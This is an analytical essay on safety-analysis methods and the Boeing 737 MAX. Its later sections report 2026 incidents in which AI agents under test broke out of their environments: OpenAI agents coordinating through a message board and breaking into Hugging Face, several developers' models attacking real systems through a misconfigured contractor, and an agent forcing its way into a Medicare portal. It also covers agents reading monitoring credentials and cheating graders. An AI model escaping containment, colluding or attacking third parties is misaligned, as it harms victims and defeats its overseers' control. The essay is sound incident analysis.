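### Starting from failed parts

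Engineers more often use failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military introduced in the late 1940s. They list each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences of each failure. They often score each failure's severity and likelihood to decide what to fix first. The method is good at finding a single part whose failure would be disastrous, but engineers usually analyse only one failure at a time.

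Fault trees, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, work in the opposite direction, from the accident back to its causes. An "or" gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an "and" gate means that all of them must occur. For rare, independent failures, engineers add the probabilities at an "or" gate, which gives a close approximation, and multiply them at an "and" gate.

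In a fault tree for "MCAS pushes the nose down by mistake", an "or" gate could join two causes, a false sensor reading and a computer fault. If their probabilities are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per flight, the probability of the event is about 1.1 in 100,000. If MCAS required two sensors to agree, an "and" gate would join their false readings and make the sensor branch far less likely, unless both sensors could fail from a common cause.

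Either method could have exposed the reliance on a single sensor, so the MAX is weaker evidence for STPA than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not fully followed the industry's existing guidance on analysing functions as a whole. STPA has a clearer advantage when commands or information are wrong even though nothing has broken. The valve light at Three Mile Island worked as designed, so a list of component failures could easily have omitted it. Engineers can add misleading displays and human decisions to a fault tree, but only if they think of them first, and people tend to underestimate whatever a tree leaves out.

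### Comparisons of the methods

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded research body, published the best-known comparison in 2013. Specialists applied several methods, including fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA, to the design of a nuclear plant's digital control system. According to Leveson, they did not know that an accident had occurred at a plant with this design, and only those using STPA identified how it happened.

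The analysts did not know about the accident, so hindsight cannot explain the result. But the result concerned a single event, and a different group of specialists used each method, so the STPA team may have been more skilled or luckier.

In a controlled experiment published in 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students use fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA to analyse train door, anti-lock braking and aircraft collision avoidance systems. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. They rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The experiment could not show whether the extra requirements would have prevented accidents.

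In a less favourable 2019 study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode analysis on a car's forward-collision avoidance system and found broadly similar results. This was one case study, and the way analysts divide a hazard into entries can affect how similar their lists look.

Together, these studies make a reasonable case for using STPA alongside other methods on systems with a lot of software. They do not show that it finds all the important interactions, since nobody has a complete list to check against. They also do not show that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

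### Cost, judgement and ranking

STPA can produce a very large number of entries. With four questions about each command, a system with 50 commands has 200 entries, or 1,000 if analysts consider each in five phases of flight. Each unsafe action may also have several causes. Analysts can begin with a coarse diagram and add detail only where it matters, but a coarse diagram may leave out the connection that causes the accident.

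The results also depend heavily on who draws the control structure. Someone who included MCAS, the stabiliser and the pilots but left out the stall warning would probably have missed the combined effect of several alarms. The method therefore works best with a team that includes pilots, maintenance staff and software engineers. Assembling that team requires much the same cooperation between departments that Boeing lacked.

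STPA does not by itself produce probabilities either, so a manager with 1,000 scenarios and money for ten changes has to rank the scenarios some other way. Leveson argues that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a software design error or for a mismatch between what pilots expect and what the machine does. Analysts can still rank scenarios by how severe the loss would be and how easily a design change would remove them.

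Boeing's figures for MCAS partly support her argument. A "hazardous" failure had to be rarer than 1 in 10 million. Boeing's analysis assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 (1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million). The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation.

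But an airline or regulator still has to decide which hazards to deal with first. EPRI later combined the two approaches in a procedure called HAZCADS, which uses STPA to find unsafe actions by digital systems and uses fault trees to judge how important those actions are to the plant.

### What changed in aircraft certification

The first safety issue on the FAA's (2021) list was MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and the second was its repeated commands. The redesigned software compares both sensors, switches MCAS off if they disagree and activates it only once for each high-angle event. Pilots must also train in a simulator. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

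In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the safety assessment. This check would cover Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, but only if someone recognised that the feature was critical.

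The FAA was slower to change its technical rules. In the early 2000s an advisory group recommended new requirements for system safety assessments, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review called the existing guidance "geriatric". The FAA issued a new rule on these assessments in August 2024. Earlier that year it also required aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, responding to them and letting employees report them confidentially.

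Congress dealt with part of the alarm problem in December 2022. It let Boeing keep the older cockpit alerting system on two further versions of the MAX, but required an additional source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Boeing also had to add both to MAX aircraft already in service.

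## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in. Yet in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and on 27 June its security staff had looked into similar activity. As at Boeing, different people knew different parts of the problem, but OpenAI's staff had weeks rather than years to put them together.

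Most of what outsiders know about the breach comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August 2026. It also published a shorter post that day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which adds some detail on what staff understood at the time.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

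### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other messages, and some probe Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which also sees an agent using the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff, who trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
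| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared software service, and it fails | Security staff, whose leaders do not know about the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI hears of it, but not of its own part |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags new activity inside OpenAI | Security staff, who begin stopping the tests |
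| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | Both companies |

The team saw both the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI does not say which team it was or whom it told.

On 27 June the on-call staff found that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and move through the network, but still advised letting the test run. In OpenAI's timeline, this was a month after the episode in late May. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, treats the two episodes as one, as if OpenAI had seen the escapes in late May and let the evaluation continue. The people who noticed something in May may have had no power to stop a test, whereas the staff on duty in June were advising on whether to stop one.

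The response on 5 July was competent by the standards of an ordinary break-in. Security staff found an unauthorised user with administrator powers, took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and told its supplier about the weakness. But OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The company's own on-call staff had already linked the suspicious activity to the board eight days earlier. The rebuild incidentally cleared the messages, although OpenAI kept the old storage. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by early on 8 July agents were back on the internet.

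This makes the July outage a precursor, much as the Davis-Besse incident was to Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox had about 18 months to act on the earlier incident, but OpenAI had only six days, which is very little time to pass a concern between departments by memo.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its link to the breach while investigating the alert of 19 July, which concerned an intrusion by agents into its research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. According to Reuters reporting carried by CTech, Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI. Four people familiar with OpenAI's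 practices told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced too much data for staff to follow in real time.

### Warnings and unread logs

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence of earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. They had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He and other researchers saw no sign that this led to a breach. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign". OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May and had told Hugging Face about the newly found activity.

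Nobody read the log entries from 13 May at the time, so they were a different kind of warning from an engineer's memorandum. They show that OpenAI was not watching closely enough, but not that anybody ignored the activity. It was also one set of odd requests among an enormous number, and Wiedermann-Moeller knew what to look for because the July breach had already happened. The observations of late May and 27 June are stronger evidence because employees saw the activity as it happened.

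### Four familiar conditions

OpenAI had accepted or encouraged each of the conditions behind the breach for an understandable reason.

| Condition | Why it was there | What it added to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced safeguards | To measure what a model can do at its most capable | Fewer checks on an agent that went beyond its task |
| Tasks no model had solved | A difficult test leaves room to measure stronger models | Agents ran out of permitted options and kept trying |
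| Shared infrastructure | Many tests needed to install software | Agents that should have worked alone could reach each other |
| Agents taking up each other's goals | OpenAI trains some models to work in teams | One agent's plan could spread to hundreds |

OpenAI did consider the reduced safeguards together with isolation, since it ran these tests in a closed environment because the usual protections were off. But it did not know how much those protections lowered the risk of an attack. A new evaluation it built after the breach showed that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the public product's instructions and surrounding software. Without that figure, nobody could have judged how strong the isolation had to be.

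ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's investigation found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each came up about 47 times as often, on average, as each of the others. The people running the test could presumably see the scores, but repeated zeros suggest that the tasks are hard, not that there is a security problem. OpenAI does not mention anyone being responsible for asking what a very persistent agent would do with a task it could not solve.

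The grading probably made this worse. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating. Cheating therefore could not lower the mark of an agent that was going to fail anyway.

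The shared service let agents install software without direct access to the internet, and agents in separate tests could all reach it. OpenAI seems not to have considered these two facts together. When agents misused the service, OpenAI lost both the barrier between tests and the barrier to the internet. This was a common-cause failure, like the flood that disabled the generators at Fukushima. Security staff examined the service closely on 5 and 6 July, but they treated the problem as a software vulnerability. They had no apparent reason to bring in alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend.

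The spread of goals between agents comes closest in this case to an unimagined risk. OpenAI worked out how this had developed only when it reread training records after the breach. It found rare cases in which agents with no permitted way to collaborate had improvised one, and it believes they were generalising from their training in teamwork.

Four conditions form only six pairs, which a small group could have discussed in an afternoon. But somebody would first have had to pick those four from a much longer list, and OpenAI names no person or team with that job. It does have a Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether safeguards are adequate for its models' capabilities, and a board-level safety committee. Both appear in the technical report as reviewers of the investigation and the remedies. OpenAI also concedes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety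 or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. This comes close to admitting that nobody was responsible for considering the conditions together.

Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, had made a related criticism by 24 July, before OpenAI published its timeline. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports Alabi's view that OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of the test, but should have done another each time an agent gained a new ability. Boeing made the same mistake when it did not update its safety assessment after redesigning MCAS. OpenAI did carry out a reassessment on 5 July, but it covered only part of the problem.

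### How rare was the combination?

OpenAI attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The breach may well have been unexpected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said a member of the security team told him they had never seen anything like it in their career.

The description "rare" is harder to accept. OpenAI's own test design brought most of the conditions together, so they were not independent. Any full run of ExploitGym at that time had reduced safeguards, the 198 unsolved tasks and the shared service. The main thing left to chance was whether agents would find each other and cooperate.

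With enough agents, that was likely to happen eventually. Suppose an agent stuck on an unsolved task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a message that another agent finds and answers. With one agent on each of the 198 tasks, the probability of at least one such exchange is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁸, or about 18 per cent. Over ten such runs, it rises to about 86 per cent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but OpenAI's agents made many attempts at each task, and by July they had been exchanging messages for two months.

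California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects OpenAI's description altogether. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. His claim is well supported if he means that some agent would probably get out, since staff had watched that happen in May. It is much less clear that anyone should have foreseen 700 agents joining an attack on another company. But OpenAI had good reason to stop the test on 27 June whether or not it could have foreseen the attack.

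### What executives reportedly knew

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that the company added no security protocols. The Times reporters had seen the messages, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

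If this is accurate, the lack of monitoring was an overridden risk, and sharing information better would not have helped, because the warning reached the people who could have slowed the tests.

The two employees' warning was much more general than Bert Dunn's memorandum before Three Mile Island, because it pointed to a missing control rather than a particular way in which agents might escape. That is less of a weakness here than in many cases, since monitoring is useful against dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

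That claim needs some discounting because OpenAI improved its review methods using what it had learned from the incident, so those methods were bound to do well on it. An alert also achieves nothing if the people who receive it decide to carry on, as they did on 27 June.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, concludes that a greedy company made a bad choice and that its management should leave. The executives' reply is good evidence of pressure to release on time, but it doesn't show how seriously they took the danger or how many other emails from worried people they received that spring.

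The decision of 27 June is the hardest to classify. The staff on duty knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, so they had the basic facts. They may have thought that suspicious activity was normal in a test of hacking ability, which would be the same kind of misjudgement that NASA's engineers made about O-ring damage. They may also have known how much managers wanted the results. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by any employee, and such reasoning would be most useful for understanding this decision.

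On present evidence, the failure on 5 July happened mainly because people did not pool what they knew. If the New York Times is right, deadline pressure better explains why monitoring was so thin beforehand. An unforeseen combination of factors explains the scale of the attack, but not why OpenAI did not stop the test earlier.

### Robinson's criticism and Altman's defence

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an Atlantic article, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches.

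Robinson criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He argues that the company rushes from launch to launch with too little care, and that it needs safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* also reports his view that AI companies have far less redundancy than those industries, although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than a meltdown. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible.

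OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave a fuller defence at a New York Times conference in November. Altman called the incident a complete mistake but said that iterative deployment is the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks appear only in real-world use. Brockman said it would be far more frightening to finish a system in isolation and then switch it on.

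Their argument applies better to public products than to this case. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the harm came from the testing that should precede deployment. Brockman could reasonably answer that it is better to discover such behaviour in a test than in a product with millions of users. But the test failed to confine the behaviour, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

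Robinson saw a dozen launches from the inside, so he is in a good position to describe OpenAI's culture. But his criticism is about how the company works in general, and it does not establish why particular people let a particular test continue. Nuclear power and aviation are also imperfect models. Both industries failed to act on some written warnings, and much of the care he admires dates from after their accidents.

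### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July and said its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review. Altman later said the company had temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work. The August report sets out longer-lasting changes to alerts and escalation, several of which address the decisions that went wrong.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed or planned | Remaining weakness |
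|---|---|---|
| Observations in late May did not reach the July response leaders | Set triggers that oblige staff to escalate behaviour such as unauthorised coordination | OpenAI was still developing the triggers in August |
| On-call staff let the test run on 27 June | Staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Staff may still see hacking as normal in a hacking test |
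| OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July | Clarify who decides to pause a test and who approves a restart | Those people still have to hear about earlier observations |
| Nobody noticed the breach as it happened | Software reads models' reasoning and pages staff day and night | Staff may face many false alarms |

The 30-minute rule is the most important of these because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, staff should pause a test unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was real, so the rule would have called for a pause. Paged staff can now end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI is working on software to end one automatically if they do not respond.

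Stopping agents quickly requires the technical means as well as permission. Advanced AI systems run on many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI is therefore building tools to find and halt every test of a given type across the company.

The rule could also produce more alarms than people can handle. AI companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once. If a company ran 20,000, and each day its monitors wrongly raised a severe alert on one in every 1,000, staff would receive 20 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, ruling them out would take ten hours of staff time. Managers would be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive. Too many alarms can also hide the important ones, as they did at Three Mile Island.

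Agents must also be unable to tamper with the systems that monitor them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. If agents can tamper with a safeguard, it may fail together with the barriers it monitors. OpenAI now says that its controls must be independent of one another, but testing is needed to establish whether they are.

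OpenAI's new arrangements did badly in an early test, if California's account is correct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's allegation that on 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI's stated goals were to notify staff within 30 minutes and have them pause a doubtful activity within another 30. Detection had clearly improved since July, when it took OpenAI a week, but the delay now came between detecting the problem and stopping it, where the June response had also failed.

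### Who has checked OpenAI's account

The only independent investigation published with OpenAI's report, by METR and Redwood Research, did not examine the company's decisions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that three researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. The researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, to read them. OpenAI did not give them access to the model behind 95 per cent of the agents.

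OpenAI also chose the period the outside researchers could study. Jackson and Ford give it as 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the observations of late May and the week in which OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outsiders, and the researchers learned a great deal about the agents. But nobody independent has published an account of what the May team reported or why the on-call staff gave the advice they did. After Challenger and Three Mile Island, presidential commissions questioned the people involved and published their memoranda.

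OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its own process. The main new claims since October come from California's lawsuit, which Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 such incidents public. That number fits poorly with the description of the July breach as an outlier, although the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks and some may have been minor. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures.

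Altman disputes California's account, and no court has tested the allegations. The state wants an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. Unless there are very many violations, the total will be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The lawsuit may matter more for the evidence it produces. Much of what outsiders know about TEPCO's decisions came out only when its engineers testified in court, and a trial in California could require OpenAI's staff to explain what they knew on 27 June.

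## AI incidents of 2026 and how slowly news of them spread

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in the earliest cases in April. Google, Meta and OpenAI had similar incidents in tests by the same small contractor, Irregular. In September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a Medicare website in June. The damage was modest, but people who could have used news of these incidents did not get it for weeks or months.

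### When each incident happened and who heard

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest account by a developer. Google and Meta have published much less, so some dates are missing.

| Developer and target | Happened | Developer noticed or heard | Told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
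| Google: three companies | May | By late July | No date published | By 18 September |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Meta: one company | No date published | Late July | No date published | 5–6 August |
| OpenAI: one website | No date published | 29 July | No date published | 4 August |

Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice the April break-in, but only six more days to announce it. OpenAI took 55 days to notice the Medicare incident and another 29 to tell Australia. Google knew by late July at the latest, and the public found out from the Wall Street Journal about seven weeks later.

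Most of the victims didn't raise the alarm. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had detected anything, and Australia's systems hadn't detected the agent either. So the developers' and contractor's own logs were the most likely place to discover the incidents.

Reading a sample of those logs would probably not have revealed the break-ins. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in. Someone who read the logs of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much quicker, and Anthropic accepts that either it or Irregular could have checked this.

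In Anthropic's most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini took no information. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed the other company's internal systems. The agent in the Medicare portal saw unpublished statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

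### An email to Services Australia

OpenAI reported the Medicare incident to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Documents that the Australian government released in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that agency staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, took the portal offline and told the national cyber-intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

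That day an aide to the responsible minister asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, whether he had involved the institute. He said he had not, because checking and fixing the problem had come first. His staff had treated the email as a report of a software weakness with "low" impact, much as OpenAI's security staff had treated the outage of 5 July. Few people would have guessed from that label that an AI agent had ignored a refusal and forced its way into a government system.

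OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It was reviewing billions of test and training runs, so some delay was reasonable. But the weakness still existed when Services Australia tested for it in September. A short first notice in August would have let the agency close it about a month earlier, leaving less time for an attacker to find it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

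The government was also cautious about publicity. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the incident without mutual agreement.

### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, founded in 2023 and based in Tel Aviv, tests AI models before release. In a typical exercise, a model tries to break into a fictional company's simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The test machines were connected to the internet when they should not have been.

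Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) both name Irregular in their own accounts. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The Business Times reports in *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* that Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins, and that Irregular said on 18 September that the break-ins were part of the same problem.

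The Medicare incident happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests, and Irregular was not involved. In *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Frenkel describes the Hugging Face breach as another of Irregular's tests, but OpenAI says that the two were separate.

Irregular calls the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that staff had not configured the isolation controls but fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The setup error explains why the models could reach the internet, but not everything they did there.

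The open connection led to break-ins because of other mistakes. In at least one case at each of the four developers, the fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. This suggests that all four used the same exercise, and a single real company may have been attacked several times, though nobody has named it. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the models had been told they had no internet access, which made real systems look like part of the exercise. Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to stop the break-ins.

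Irregular's error was therefore a common-cause failure, since it removed the same barrier for four customers at once. Each developer also erred by relying on that barrier without checking it. Anthropic describes a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and says it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This attitude is more useful than Meta's because the next contractor may make a different mistake.

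A test that the UK government's AI Security Institute began on 25 July shows how much monitoring can help. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and some went beyond the permitted targets. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. An OpenAI model had also used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Neither developer could have discovered this by testing only its own model.

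### What an earlier warning could have changed

If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the first break-in in April, the repair that later took Irregular a day could have prevented Google's incidents in May. The rival developers would not have needed to talk to one another, because Irregular worked for all of them.

News did spread quickly this way in July. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a website. OpenAI learned of this second problem eight days after announcing the first.

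OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet in late May. If the company had told other developers then, Anthropic might have started its review about eight weeks earlier. But an escape without a victim would have seemed less urgent, and Anthropic might not have acted on it.

A contractor can warn its customers, but it has reasons not to warn anyone else. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular later said it had told all the affected developers in late July, so it already knew about Google when it declined to answer. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company timed its statement to let some of the parties finish their own disclosures. This was considerate towards its clients, but developers who used other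 contractors had to wait for public statements to learn that they should check their isolation.

### Legal duties to report

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Constantin points out that this duty begins once a company places a model on the market, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but such testing normally means a planned trial. A lawyer could still argue that the Act applies to a model loose on the internet.

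The duty could apply more easily to a model already on sale. Even then, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft of several hundred rows of data might not qualify. A voluntary code of practice goes further, committing its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

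California's law on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, took effect in January 2026. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins in the table would probably not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

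These laws mainly concern disasters, but the break-ins of 2026 were closer to precursors. America's nuclear regulator scores precursors by what they might have led to, whereas the AI laws mostly go by the harm done. Their deadlines also start when a company discovers an incident or decides that one has occurred. Searching logs thoroughly, as Anthropic did, therefore creates work and legal risk that a company can avoid by never reading them.

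State prosecutors can demand evidence after an incident becomes public. Constantin reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. Such demands may reveal who made a bad decision, but they come too late to warn another developer.

Companies can also share information voluntarily. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four developers, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions the Forum in its account of the Irregular incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a public register of AI incidents, but it is based on news reports, so it can't be used to warn anyone about an incident the press has not found. Its entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing,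 Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated a month after Anthropic's announcement.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR, the research group that studied the agents in the Hugging Face breach, wants developers to log every incident in which an agent misbehaves and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. By May 2026, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done.

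The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out two groups of questions. The first is about what the agent did: which safeguards were active, how its reasoning changed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about why it acted that way, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's fix would remove the cause.

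Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts from a shorter one first.

This is far more access than METR had in August, when OpenAI did not let it use the main model. METR has some stake in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the work, but few other groups have the skills to do it.

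The questions suit the Hugging Face breach better than the Irregular incidents. Training data might explain why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer model stopped, but not why nobody checked a contractor's network for three months. To explain that, investigators would have to ask in their interviews who was responsible for the isolation and what each company thought the other had checked.

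### Reasons for keeping quiet

Publishing everything could harm the victims, so Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants a law that makes companies publish records of what their agents did. But the most useful warning in July was that test machines might have an open internet connection, and Irregular could have told every developer that without naming a victim or describing an attack.

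Liability is harder to deal with, because a frank report can give a prosecutor evidence, so a company's lawyers have good reason to recommend saying little. An Australian taskforce is considering whether the Medicare incident was a crime, and California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. But protecting companies from punishment for anything they report would go too far, because they could then escape responsibility for reckless tests by reporting them.

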